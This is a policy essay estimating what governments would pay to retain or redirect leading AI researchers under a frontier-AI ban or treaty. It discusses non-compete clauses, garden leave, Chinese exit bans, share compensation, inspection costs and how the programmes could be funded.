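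The biggest difference between AI and the Manhattan Project is the number of employers. No company could sell an atomic bomb, but thousands of companies use AI, and private laboratories do most of the leading research. Hatz notes that critics of the nuclear comparison often cite AI's wide uses and the role of private organisations in developing it. In 1945 a university could hire a physicist away from Los Alamos with a good professor's salary. Today the US government's AI testing centre pays at most about a tenth of what an average OpenAI research scientist earns.

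Wartime wage controls also kept other employers from bidding up scientists' pay while the bomb was being built. Los Alamos faced that kind of competition only after the war. An approved AI laboratory will face it from the first day unless a government limits what AI companies can offer or makes it harder for researchers to accept their offers.

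## Non-compete clauses, paid leave between jobs and exit bans

The Army kept the youngest scientists at Los Alamos by drafting them. Today, a company can make an outside offer harder to accept by writing a waiting period into its contracts, so that a researcher who resigns can't join a competitor for months. A government can refuse to let the researcher leave the country. Both raise the barrier (r) in the staying condition.

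### Google DeepMind's clauses in Britain

In spring 2025, the press reported that London-based Google DeepMind was using non-compete clauses to keep British staff from joining rival labs. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*, staff who quit had to wait months before joining companies like OpenAI or Microsoft, especially if they had worked on key projects such as the Gemini models. Some senior researchers had to spend a year on paid *garden leave*, when they could not take another job.

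Someone on garden leave is usually still employed, drawing a salary but doing no work. A non-compete clause usually takes effect after the job ends, and a British employer doesn't have to pay the person while it lasts.

The money did not satisfy everyone at DeepMind. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" one former employee asked Business Insider, adding that a year is "forever in AI". Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, complained publicly that researchers were contacting him in despair about the clauses. Microsoft was competing with DeepMind to hire such researchers, so he had his own reasons to oppose the clauses.

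Under English law, a non-compete is unenforceable unless the employer can show that it is reasonable, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). Courts are likely to accept one longer than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances. But an employee who challenges a clause risks paying the employer's legal costs as well as their own, so even a clause that may be unenforceable can keep people from leaving.

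Britain's rules may soon change. In September 2026 Inherent Labs, a startup founded by former DeepMind employees, published an open letter from 20 founders against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave. Сизов (2026) reports in *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* that British startups think the restrictions put them at a disadvantage to Californian ones. On 9 October Andy Burnham, the prime minister, promised legislation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *The Government Renews Its Pledge To Restrict Non-compete Clauses* (2026), he called it the "Bosman ruling for the innovation sector", a reference to the 1995 judgment that let footballers change clubs at the end of their contracts without a transfer fee.

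The government has not chosen between banning non-competes, limiting their length and requiring employers to pay people while they wait. A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026) expects a detailed position in early 2027. The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, favours a ban for people below a salary threshold and a limit on length for everyone else. Under that rule, DeepMind could still make a well-paid researcher wait, though perhaps not for a year. Ward-Brennan's *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* (2026) predicts that employers will use more garden leave if the new law covers only non-competes.

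These clauses seem to keep people in their jobs. The Department for Business and Trade cites a 2019 study which found that employees stay longer where courts enforce non-competes more strictly, especially in knowledge-intensive work. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 13 of the 29 authors named on the AlphaFold2 paper, on predicting protein shapes, have left DeepMind. David Silver, who helped create the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to start a company in London that investors have valued at $5.1 billion. The clauses have not stopped senior people from leaving, but these figures don't show whether they delayed anyone's next job, since a researcher who had to wait a year would still be counted as a departure.

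### The price of a year's delay

Suppose a researcher at a British lab gets a salary of £500,000 plus shares. A competitor offers £5 million a year, which the researcher expects to earn for four years, for a total of £20 million. If the lab can impose a year of leave at full salary, during which no shares vest, the researcher gets £500,000 in the first year and £5 million in each of the next three, or £15.5 million in total. The delay reduces the offer's value by £4.5 million, or 22.5%.

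With M at zero, the lab has to pay £3.875 million a year to keep this researcher, down from £5 million. It saves £1.125 million a year on each such researcher who stays, and pays the £500,000 only when one leaves. A lab with 100 such researchers, ten of whom leave each year, would save about £100 million a year on the 90 who stay and spend £5 million on leave.

The result depends heavily on the terms:

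| Terms of the bar | Value of the offer | Share lost (r) |
|---|---|---|
| One year at full salary | £15.5 million of £20 million | 22.5% |
| One year without pay | £15 million of £20 million | 25% |
| One year at £3 million, because shares keep vesting | £18 million of £20 million | 10% |
| Six months at full salary | £17.75 million of £20 million | 11.25% |
| One year at full salary, and the offer falls to £4 million a year in the meantime | £12.5 million of £20 million | 37.5% |
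| One year at full salary, if high pay lasts ten years | £45.5 million of £50 million | 9% |

Paying researchers their salary during a non-compete hardly weakens it, because £500,000 is small next to the offer. France, Germany and Italy already require employers to pay people during a non-compete, and employers have little reason to object to doing so for highly paid researchers. Some people would also enjoy a year off, which lowers r a little.

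A competitor could offset the researcher's loss with a signing bonus of £4.5 million, but it would still have to wait a year for the person to start. A company trying to catch up may mind the delay more than the bonus. It might therefore bid less, and the bar would then lower P as well.

Paid leave between jobs would be cheap for a public institute. A year at the UK AI Security Institute's top rate costs about £167,000, including pension contributions. But a one-year bar would mean that someone who joined the institute for two years gave up three years of industry pay instead of two. The bar would therefore deter recruits, although it would help the institute keep its current staff.

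A government would also want a different clause from DeepMind's. DeepMind loses when a researcher goes to Anthropic, but a government that oversees both companies doesn't. It could let researchers move freely between approved institutions and make them wait only before joining an employer outside the system. Researchers would probably resent this much less than DeepMind's clause. The British government might need a new law to do it, because English courts ask whether a restriction protects the employer's business rather than public safety.

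Garden leave also has the weakness of any scheme that pays researchers to stay idle, because nobody oversees what they do with the year.

### California and unvested shares

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have their headquarters in California, where non-compete clauses are void under section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code. The rule dates from 1872 and applies to contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's supreme court refused to make an exception for narrow or reasonable restrictions on employees. Since 2024 the ban has also covered contracts signed outside California.

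The rule has a few exceptions. For example, a company that buys a startup can stop the founders who sold it from competing. Employers can't easily use garden leave to get around the rule, because most Californian employees can resign at any time, and an employer can't keep someone employed after they quit.

Californian labs rely on unvested shares instead. A researcher who would lose $4.5 million in shares by resigning has about as much reason to stay as one who would lose $4.5 million by waiting a year to start a new job. But shares cost the employer much more than garden leave, because every researcher who stays receives them, while the employer pays for garden leave only when someone resigns.

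Shares are also less effective at keeping a researcher whom a rich competitor wants, because the competitor can replace the shares with its own or with cash, as some of Meta's offers did, though it can't give back a year of work lost between jobs. Shares also become less effective as they vest, so a company has to keep granting new ones.

A public laboratory has no shares to give, but it could promise a large bonus to anyone who stays for, say, four years and doesn't leave for an unapproved employer. Similarly, the Department for Business and Trade expects that some British companies would respond to a ban on non-competes by taking deferred pay away from people who join a competitor.

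### Chinese limits on travel

The Chinese government has gone much further than any employer could. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States for fear of data leaks, technology theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

By May 2026 some AI researchers in China needed permission to go abroad. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes approval requirements for people who do advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The government had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and executives at state firms, but extending the restrictions to private companies was unusual. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, so a brilliant junior engineer could need approval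 when their manager does not.

Founders have faced stricter treatment. Manus, an AI startup, had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. Despite the move, Chinese authorities barred two of its co-founders from leaving China while investigating the deal, according to the Financial Times. The government later ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

Since September 2026, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives have also needed permission to travel, even for short trips, according to Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, also from Bloomberg. An executive whose family has to stay at home has a strong reason to come back.

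*怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) describes a separate regulation, in force since 15 September, that lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they break export control or technology transfer rules in ways that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. This regulation is public, but most of what is known about the approval list comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. They did not say how many researchers are on the list or how often officials refuse a request.

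An exit ban removes only foreign offers, and the government has no reason to object if a researcher moves from DeepSeek to ByteDance. If a senior researcher at DeepSeek could earn $10 million a year in California and $2.8 million at another Chinese company, a ban would leave DeepSeek competing only with the $2.8 million. That would cut its cost by $7.2 million a year, a much larger share than a year of garden leave would save.

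Nobody has published figures on how the limits have changed recruitment or emigration. Bloomberg's report suggests that the limits could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to hire and keep people. Toby Walsh, an AI expert at the University of New South Wales, thinks China did a "very good job" of bringing researchers home, but that their trips back may now be "one way journeys", according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. A Chinese researcher in San Francisco may decide not to return to China if they want to be able to leave again.

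The limits may also fail to stop some of the people they target. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes an analyst named Li, who expects elite researchers and founders to keep finding ways across borders despite visa rules and security reviews, while students and mid-career engineers move less. That is plausible for visas, which well-connected people can often get, but less so for a list that officials draw up specifically to stop the elite from leaving.

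### Early departures and resentment

An ambitious engineer in Beijing knows that success may put them on the exit-ban list, and that the government plans to add more names. The safest time to go abroad is therefore early in a career, before the engineer has done anything important. Bloomberg's reports raise the possibility of such early departures, which would hurt China most in the long run because it would lose people before they had done their best work there.

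Announcing an exit ban in advance makes the problem worse. Suppose 30 of a country's 1,000 leading researchers normally move abroad each year. If the government announces that it will close the borders in six months and 100 leave before then, the country loses more researchers in those six months than it normally would in three years, probably including many of those with the best foreign offers. Chinese agencies avoid such a rush by notifying people individually, but everyone who has not yet been notified then has reason to wonder whether they will be next.

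Restrictions may also discourage students from entering the field. That would be a serious problem for a national project that needs a steady supply of researchers, but it might be a benefit under a treaty meant to reduce the number of people working on frontier AI.

Resentment is harder to estimate in money, and it can cancel the saving. In the British example, the bar stops being worthwhile if it lowers M by more than £1.125 million a year, and few people would demand that much to accept it. But a colleague with a salary of £300,000 and an outside offer of £600,000 a year for four years would lose £300,000 to the bar, or 12.5% of the offer, while the lab would save only £75,000 a year. Many people might want more than that in return for giving up the right to change jobs. Such restrictions make most sense for the few researchers with enormous offers.

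A dispute at DeepMind in October 2026 shows that a contract can anger staff even when it doesn't reduce their pay. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had quit over Google's military work, published a clause from a 2024 agreement that he said "forbids any criticism forever". IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that dozens of British staff joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some posted an emoji that read "1984". Google told staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and it removed the lifetime restriction from new contracts but not existing ones.

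A clause like this is a particularly bad idea for an oversight institution. MIRI's draft treaty relies partly on researchers reporting forbidden work. British law voids contract terms that stop employees from making protected disclosures, such as reporting a danger to health and safety, but one DeepMind employee feared the clause would silence people anyway.

An exit ban restricts the liberty of people who have committed no crime, and that matters apart from its effect on cost. China now applies its approval rule to some researchers' children as well. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to leave any country, though it allows restrictions necessary for national security. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

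The US government would have trouble copying China's exit bans. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court treated travel abroad as part of the liberty the Constitution protects. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), it let the government revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents. The courts would therefore probably let the government stop an individual who was about to take secrets abroad, but they would be much less likely to let it bar a whole profession from leaving the country.

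The US government has more freedom to restrict foreigners, but this can easily backfire. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including those living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. A similar rule for laboratory staff would shut many foreign researchers out of approved work and give them a good reason to leave the country.

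### When delay has value

The former DeepMind employee who complained that a year is "forever in AI" also gave the reason a company would pay for a year of leave. According to the trend cited by Scher and colleagues, training a model to a given level takes a third as many operations each year as it did the year before. A competitor that learned only last year's methods would therefore need about three times as much computing power as one with current methods to get the same result.

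Secrecy agreements alone can't keep a lab's knowledge from competitors. Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026) points out that sensitive knowledge can be hard to separate from an employee's accumulated experience, so a court may accept a temporary bar on working for a competitor where a duty of confidentiality would not be enough. A researcher who leaves will still remember how the lab mixes training data, but the bar can last until the lab has changed its method.

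A waiting period between jobs helps a government worried about dangerous AI less than it helps a company. Year-old knowledge is worth little to a company because its competitors have found something better by then. But a year-old method for building a dangerous system still works, probably on cheaper chips. And if a treaty stopped most frontier research, new methods would appear more slowly, so a researcher would still know nearly as much as anyone else after a year's wait.

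Delay can still give a government time to act. If researchers must give notice before leaving for an unapproved employer, officials can ask what the job involves, make a counter-offer or arrange to monitor the new laboratory. Three months' notice might be enough. It would reduce the value of the researcher's £5 million offer by less than 6%, and the researcher could keep working with colleagues in the meantime.

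## The bill for 150, 1,000 and 5,000 researchers

A government that wants to keep leading AI researchers in approved institutions has to decide how many people to pay and how much each needs. There are rough estimates of the number, but the pay levels in the scenarios are assumptions, set close to what companies paid in 2025 and 2026. The real cost could easily be half or twice as much.

### Counting the researchers

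Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors named in public documents for six models: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, and 544 combined for the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. They then nearly doubled the total to allow for other companies, including Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish enough detail for a count.

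The estimate is probably too low now. Anthropic alone grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, though many are not technical staff.

A much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to building the most advanced models. Scher and colleagues cite David Luan, who ran Amazon's research lab for artificial general intelligence. He said in a 2025 interview that he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute".

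Luan's figure is one person's judgement, and it is hard to reconcile with the Chinese recruiter's estimate that about 200 people in China alone can lead large-scale training. Wallstreetcn also reports that ByteDance had a list of a few hundred names when it began recruiting core researchers in 2024. Luan, the recruiter and ByteDance probably had different jobs in mind.

A programme could also cover many more people. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend top AI conferences. If the 65,000 outside the core 5,000 each needed $200,000 a year, the annual cost would be $13 billion. Most of them could not build a frontier model, so the programme would not need to pay them to avoid that work.

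### Three programmes at full price

Suppose first that researchers place no value on the post itself (M is zero) and that nothing stops them from taking another job (r is zero). The government then has to match the outside offer in full.

| Group | People | Assumed yearly pay | Cost per year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most sought-after | 150 | $50 million | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
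| Other critical researchers | 850 | $5 million | $4.25 billion | $11.75 billion |
| Remaining technical staff | 4,000 | $1.5 million | $6 billion | $17.75 billion |

The 150 most sought-after researchers are 3% of the people but account for 42% of the bill, so the total depends heavily on how many people are in that group and what they earn. Only a few researchers are known to have had offers of around $50 million a year. If 30 people needed that much and the other 120 needed $10 million, the group would cost $2.7 billion and the full programme about $13 billion. If 500 people could get $50 million, the full programme would cost $33.5 billion.

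Errors in the pay assumed for the lower-ranked 4,000 researchers matter less. The $1.5 million figure is OpenAI's average share award and excludes salary. Raising it to $2 million would add $2 billion to the bill. Lower pay in China would reduce the bill. About a fifth of the contributors Scher and colleagues counted worked on Chinese models, and if a fifth of the 4,000 earned $350,000, the bill would fall by about $900 million.

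Hiring in Europe might save some money too. Xataka quotes Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI platform Hugging Face, as saying that the pay of one Silicon Valley software engineer would hire three or four equally good ones in Europe. But OpenAI's London office spends about $3 million per employee, so the savings may disappear wherever an American lab opens an office.

The government would also have to decide which group each researcher belongs in. Moving one from $1.5 million to $5 million adds $3.5 million a year, so if it were generous with 500 of them, it would add $1.75 billion a year. It could ask for proof of a better offer, but that would give researchers a good reason to collect offers they didn't intend to accept.

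### What mission and barriers would save

Changing two assumptions shows how mission and barriers affect the bill. A 25% barrier is roughly the effect of a one-year wait before a new job when the high pay lasts four years. The non-pay value of $500,000 a year is a guess. It equals what an OpenAI research scientist on $2 million a year would give up at the 25% discount Stern found among biologists.

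| Assumptions | 150 people | 1,000 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 0, r = 0 | $7.5 billion | $11.75 billion | $17.75 billion |
| M = $500,000, r = 0 | $7.4 billion | $11.25 billion | $15.25 billion |
| M = 0, r = 25% | $5.6 billion | $8.8 billion | $13.3 billion |
| M = $500,000, r = 25% | $5.55 billion | $8.3 billion | $10.8 billion |
| M = minus $500,000, r = 0 | $7.6 billion | $12.25 billion | $20.25 billion |

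A mission worth $500,000 to each researcher cuts the bill for 5,000 people by 14%, but for the top 150 by only 1%. A government that can afford only one improvement should work on the mission if it needs many ordinary researchers, and on barriers if it needs a few famous ones. If M grows in proportion to pay, the mission matters much more for the top researchers. With M at 25% of the outside offer and r at 25%, each of the three programmes would cost half its full price.

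A single pay scale would add to these totals. Suppose M is minus $1 million for 400 of the 4,000 researchers and zero for the rest. Paying only those 400 the extra million costs $400 million a year, but paying it to all 4,000 costs $4 billion.

### Replacing unvested shares

The loss of unvested shares is easy to count twice. If a researcher has $3 million of shares left to vest over two years and the government pays $1.5 million a year, the salary already covers that loss. The government owes extra only if the shares have become worth more than its estimate of the outside offer allows for.

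Before its stock market listing, Anthropic had to publish how much its employees' options were worth. An option lets an employee buy a share at a fixed price, which averaged $2.89 at Anthropic. According to IBTimes UK, the options were worth $98.2 billion at the end of June 2026, and $50.1 billion of that had vested. If the employees had all left then, they would have given up as much as $48.1 billion.

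NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* describes a second form of pay, restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that mostly vest over four years. Anthropic had not yet recorded $23.7 billion of their cost. Adding the unvested options brings the total to about $72 billion, or $13.5 million for each of the 5,300 employees. The average could be misleading, because people who joined early probably hold most of the options.

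Company accounts greatly understate this loss because companies generally record a share award at its value on the day they grant it. Anthropic had only $3.1 billion of expense left to record on share awards other than restricted stock units. Most of those awards were presumably options, and the unvested options alone were worth about 15 times that amount.

Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 researchers each have $13.5 million of shares due to vest over the next two years. At the programme's average pay of $3.55 million a year, two years' pay would cover $7.1 million of that, leaving about $6.4 million each. Making up the difference would be a one-time cost of $6.4 billion, or $32 billion if all 5,000 had as much in unvested shares.

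The cost of replacing unvested options could rise or fall by billions of dollars within a day. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November 2026, and they opened at $111.50, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If the June figures assumed a price of $50, the same unvested options would have been worth about $110 billion at the opening price. A government would do better to promise a fixed sum on a fixed date than to replace whatever the shares are worth.

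A ban on frontier work would reduce this cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core plan as building AI that improves AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals otherwise. If a treaty made that plan illegal, the share price would probably collapse. Researchers would then lose most of their unvested wealth whether or not they joined an approved institution, so the government would not have to replace it to recruit them. Researchers might still demand compensation, and shareholders certainly would.

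### Compared with other budgets

The science centres spent $328.5 million on projects from 1994 to March 2001, or a little over $600 million in 2025 prices. The programme for 150 people would spend that much in about a month, and the one for 5,000 in less than two weeks. According to GAO, the US Energy Department had committed another $126 million to two similar programmes by the end of 2000, but including that money does not change the comparison much.

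Government AI institutes also have far smaller budgets than these programmes would need. Keeping 150 people at full price would cost 84 times the UK AI Security Institute's £66 million (about $89 million) a year. The $10 million that the US Commerce Department's centre received in fiscal 2026 would pay one of those 150 people for about ten weeks.

The bill looks small only compared with what companies spend on AI. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The largest programme would cost 2.4% of that and the smallest about 1%. But companies expect their data centres to earn money, and a government would get no revenue from keeping researchers away from dangerous work.

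Retention keeps researchers doing frontier work, so its cost includes computing power as well as salaries. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, spread over several years. For a national project competing at that level, $17.75 billion in salaries would be a minor expense. Redirection needs far less computing power. The Federation of American Scientists expects evaluating models to take only millions of dollars a year in computing, so salaries would make up most of the bill.

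### When companies can keep hiring

Hiring researchers away from companies doesn't stop private frontier work as long as that work stays legal. Suppose a government hires the people in the 150 most important posts for $50 million each. The companies still need to fill those posts, so they offer $30 million each to the next 150 people, who used to earn $5 million. If the government wants to keep those researchers as well, it has to pay another $4.5 billion a year, and the companies can then recruit from the next group.

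宁 argues that the very high pay belongs to whichever post is limiting progress at the time, whoever fills it. If so, when the government hired people out of those posts, their replacements would get the high pay. The replacements might be less able, and progress would then slow for a while, though nobody knows by how much.

Companies already lose key people and carry on. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed team, which builds the company's AI models, in about a year. Roughly 30 went to Tencent, where one now leads work on models that handle images and video as well as text. World Journal reports that Seed is still hiring and has been expanding its recruitment in the United States.

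AI companies can outspend a government for a long time. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion from its listing, enough to pay 150 people $50 million a year each for more than ten years. 宁 recounts that Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, called Meta's offers of up to $100 million fairly cheap compared with the value companies create. A government that bid against these companies would push researchers' pay up further, including the pay of those it already employed.

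A smaller aim might still justify the cost. A government that only wants to test models and understand what companies are doing needs perhaps a few dozen volunteers, and does not have to hire every replacement.

### When frontier work is illegal

A ban would remove the jobs companies are bidding to fill. The drop in the outside offer depends on which countries join, as a second set of assumed pay levels illustrates. For simplicity, all 5,000 researchers are assumed to live in countries with the ban.

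| Situation | Top 150 | Next 850 | Other 4,000 | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private frontier work is legal | $50 million | $5 million | $1.5 million | $17.75 billion |
| One country bans it and others keep hiring | $14 million | $2.8 million | $600,000 | $6.9 billion |
| A treaty covers every leading country | $2 million | $1 million | $500,000 | $3.2 billion |

For a ban in one country, the $14 million and $2.8 million figures are close to the top of what Chinese companies pay their own leading researchers, and the $600,000 figure is within the range that trading firms pay new machine learning PhDs. The figures for a treaty are guesses at what researchers could earn in finance or permitted AI work with 5,000 of them looking for jobs at the same time.

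#### A ban in one country

If only the United States banned frontier work, Chinese companies would have an easier time hiring Americans. World Journal cites a Carnegie China study which found that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 AI researchers in 2025, while China had a net loss of 1,729. Pay is one reason people stay in America, but many also want to work on the most advanced models. The newspaper reports that even a senior engineer at Meta might take a more junior job at Anthropic for that reason. After an American ban, researchers who wanted to work on those models would have to go abroad.

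Some researchers would not have to move at first. MiniMax was advertising 16 jobs in San Francisco, and no broad American rule stops Chinese AI companies from hiring engineers there. An American ban would have to cover foreign companies' US offices as well as American companies.

American researchers might still cost Chinese companies less than they do now. ByteDance reportedly tries to offer 50% more than OpenAI and Anthropic because they are bidding for the same researchers. Once they stopped bidding, ByteDance would only have to offer enough to make moving worthwhile.

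Even a successful programme of this kind would gain little time. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might give the world about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. At $6.9 billion a year, the United States would pay about $3.4 billion to keep its researchers at home for those six months, after which Chinese researchers could continue the work.

#### A treaty

Under a treaty that covered every leading country, the government would not have to match every outside offer. A researcher who takes a job developing diagnostic software at a hospital is doing permitted work, so nobody has to pay that person to stay in a government institute. If half of the 4,000 researchers found jobs like this, the bill would fall from $3.2 billion to $2.2 billion.

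Such jobs are already drawing experienced people away from large model builders. ChinaTechNews reports that more than 100 senior engineers and executives left leading Chinese internet companies within a year. Some went to rival labs, but others started specialised AI companies or helped traditional industries use AI. A recruiter says only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford large-scale training from scratch.

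Trading firms would be a less comfortable destination, because some have the computing power and labs to do AI research themselves. The Business Times quotes Charles Martinez of G-Research, a London trading firm, saying his company has "one of the most powerful computing resources in the world". JPMorgan Chase, XTX Markets and others have their own AI labs. A government could let researchers work there, but it would have to inspect those labs too. Trading firms also couldn't hire everyone. G-Research employs only about 1,000 people, so a sudden supply of 5,000 AI researchers would probably push salaries down.

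The most dangerous offers would come from secret projects, and approved institutions could not realistically match them. A government building superintelligence in secret could pay 20 people $50 million each a year, for a total of $1 billion. A researcher who earns $2 million at an approved institution, and doesn't value the post beyond its pay, would do better to leave unless obstacles removed at least 96% of the secret offer's value. Many people would refuse on grounds of conscience, but for the rest the main deterrent has to be the risk of prison. Scher and colleagues write that penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that countries consider making deliberate work on superintelligence a crime against humanity.

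Rewards for reporting secret projects could be good value. The draft treaty would offer whistleblowers incentives and protection, and its commentary mentions money and asylum. If a government paid $10 million for each genuine tip and received ten a year, it would spend $100 million a year, about 3% of the bill under a treaty. Anyone a secret project approached could then report it for the reward, so the project would have to recruit fewer people or be very sure of those it asked. Whoever runs the scheme would have to check for fake projects set up to claim the reward.

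The draft treaty is meant to last until superintelligence is safe to build, which could take decades. At $3.2 billion a year, twenty years would cost $64 billion, though the yearly bill should shrink as researchers retire or their knowledge becomes obsolete. New researchers would replace some of them, but the treaty would prohibit teaching the forbidden methods, so the number of people who need paying should grow more slowly than the field does now.

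### Who would pay

The simplest source of money is general taxation. The largest programme at full price would cost each American about $52 a year if the United States paid for it alone. Several governments could share the cost, as they did for the science centres, where the United States provided about 48% of the project money, the European Union 32% and Japan 11%. If they split the $3.2 billion treaty bill in the same proportions, they would pay about $1.5 billion, $1 billion and $360 million a year. China would presumably pay for its own researchers and might not want outside funding.

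A levy would make AI companies pay. At 2.5% of the $725 billion that the four companies planned to invest, it would raise $18 billion. Data centre owners could pass on the cost, so the levy would also reach companies that rent computing power. Companies might respond by building abroad, so no country would want to charge much more than its neighbours.

A ban would reduce both the levy's revenue and the need for it. The draft treaty would let data centres keep running existing models, so companies would still have a reason to maintain and replace some of their equipment. If their investment fell by 80%, to $145 billion, a levy of 2.2% would cover the $3.2 billion bill. If investment fell further, ministers would have to cover any shortfall from taxes.

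Voluntary contributions are unlikely to cover much of the cost. Private companies paid for $9.3 million of the science centres' projects, less than 3% of the total, and chose work that interested them commercially. Philanthropists could offer more now. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, though the pledges are not legally binding. The Federation of American Scientists mentions a proposal for a charitable foundation that would raise private money for the Commerce Department's measurement agency and run fellowships. But a fund that depends on a lab's founders should not pay the people who inspect that lab, because their findings could cost the fund money.

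Governments could avoid most of the cost by leaving researchers where they are. Companies would keep employing them and paying their salaries and shares, and the government would pay only for inspectors. Scher and colleagues would let companies keep their data centres if these were monitored, and point out that the United States already puts two resident inspectors in every commercial nuclear power plant.

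If 25 labs are worth inspecting and each needs 20 inspectors who earn $300,000, inspection would cost $150 million a year, less than 1% of the cost of paying all 5,000 researchers at full price. But inspectors who understand frontier research could earn far more at the labs. At $2 million each, they would cost $1 billion a year, which is still much cheaper than employing the researchers. Researchers who stayed at the labs would keep their unvested shares, so nobody would have to replace them, though some inspectors might have to give up theirs.

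According to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic is already willing to host outside evaluators, but will slow its frontier work only if the rest of the industry does too. Companies would therefore probably resist inspection less than limits on what they can build.

Relying on inspected companies to pay researchers would be a poor way to fund a ban. A company has no reason to pay someone $5 million a year for skills it is no longer allowed to use. It would move some researchers to permitted products and dismiss the rest, and the government would then have to support those it dismissed or let them look for work elsewhere. A treaty could require companies to keep paying former frontier researchers for a year or two, which would give public institutes time to hire them.

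### Public tolerance of such salaries

A salary of $50 million is 125 times the US president's. It is also about 950 times the pay of the median full-time worker in Britain, who earned about £39,000 in 2025. Voters might accept such salaries at a private company but object to paying them through taxes.

The payments would be harder to defend because, under a ban, the government would be giving the most money to people who had helped create the danger, partly to keep them from making it worse. A nurse whose pay had been frozen might reasonably call this a ransom. Some researchers would dislike it too, particularly those who had refused to work at frontier labs and would therefore receive nothing.

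Generous payments could also attract people into the field. If 1,000 students learned frontier methods to qualify for $1.5 million a year each, they would add $1.5 billion to the annual bill and 1,000 people to the group that needs watching. The government could prevent this by paying only people who had done frontier work before a fixed date. It should choose a date before it announces the scheme. It would also need records it could check, which the US Energy Department lacked when it paid former Soviet scientists.

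Capping pay at $5 million would look more reasonable and save $6.75 billion a year compared with paying full price. But while companies could still bid for researchers, the cap would keep only those of the top 150 who valued the post itself at $45 million a year or couldn't leave. In the scenarios with a treaty, nobody needs more than $2 million, so a government would find the payments much easier to defend if it banned frontier work first.

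Researchers would worry about whether the money would last, because a legislature that votes on the budget each year can stop paying after an election. A researcher who expects this will ask for more now. For example, someone who needs $2 million a year for five years but expects payments to end after two would have to be paid $5 million in each of those two years to receive the same total. Putting all five years of money into a fund at the start would reduce this problem, but it would be harder to get through the legislature.

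### Automation and the price of researchers

AI that does AI research could raise the cost of researchers before lowering it. As long as AI systems still need someone to choose the questions and judge the results, one good researcher can direct the work of many systems. Companies would then bid more for the people with the best judgement and less for those whose work the systems can do. If the top 150 cost $100 million each and everyone else's pay halved, the full bill would rise from $17.75 billion to about $20 billion, with three quarters of it going to those 150.

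If AI systems could also choose the research questions, chips would matter more than researchers. 宁's argument implies that researchers would then lose the extra pay, even if they were as good as before, because their work would no longer limit progress. The outside offer would fall, so a programme that paid people to stay away from frontier work would get cheaper. It would also achieve less, since a secret project could do without those researchers.

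A secret project that is partly automated would be especially hard to stop with money. If AI systems cut the staff it needs from 20 people to three, and each is paid $50 million a year, its annual pay bill would fall from $1 billion to $150 million, and only three people could report it. Governments would have to rely more on controlling chips and access to AI systems. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before AI can automate much of this research, partly because governments would otherwise have to police how people use existing models as well as how companies train new ones.

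Nobody knows when each of these changes would happen, so long contracts at 2026 prices would be risky. Promising 150 people $50 million a year each for ten years would cost $75 billion. If automation made their skills ordinary after three years, $52.5 billion of that would go to people whom no frontier lab, legal or secret, still wanted to hire. One-year contracts would avoid this, but a researcher who expects to become replaceable would want more money up front. A three-year contract with annual reviews might be a workable compromise, provided that the government can raise pay as well as cut it.
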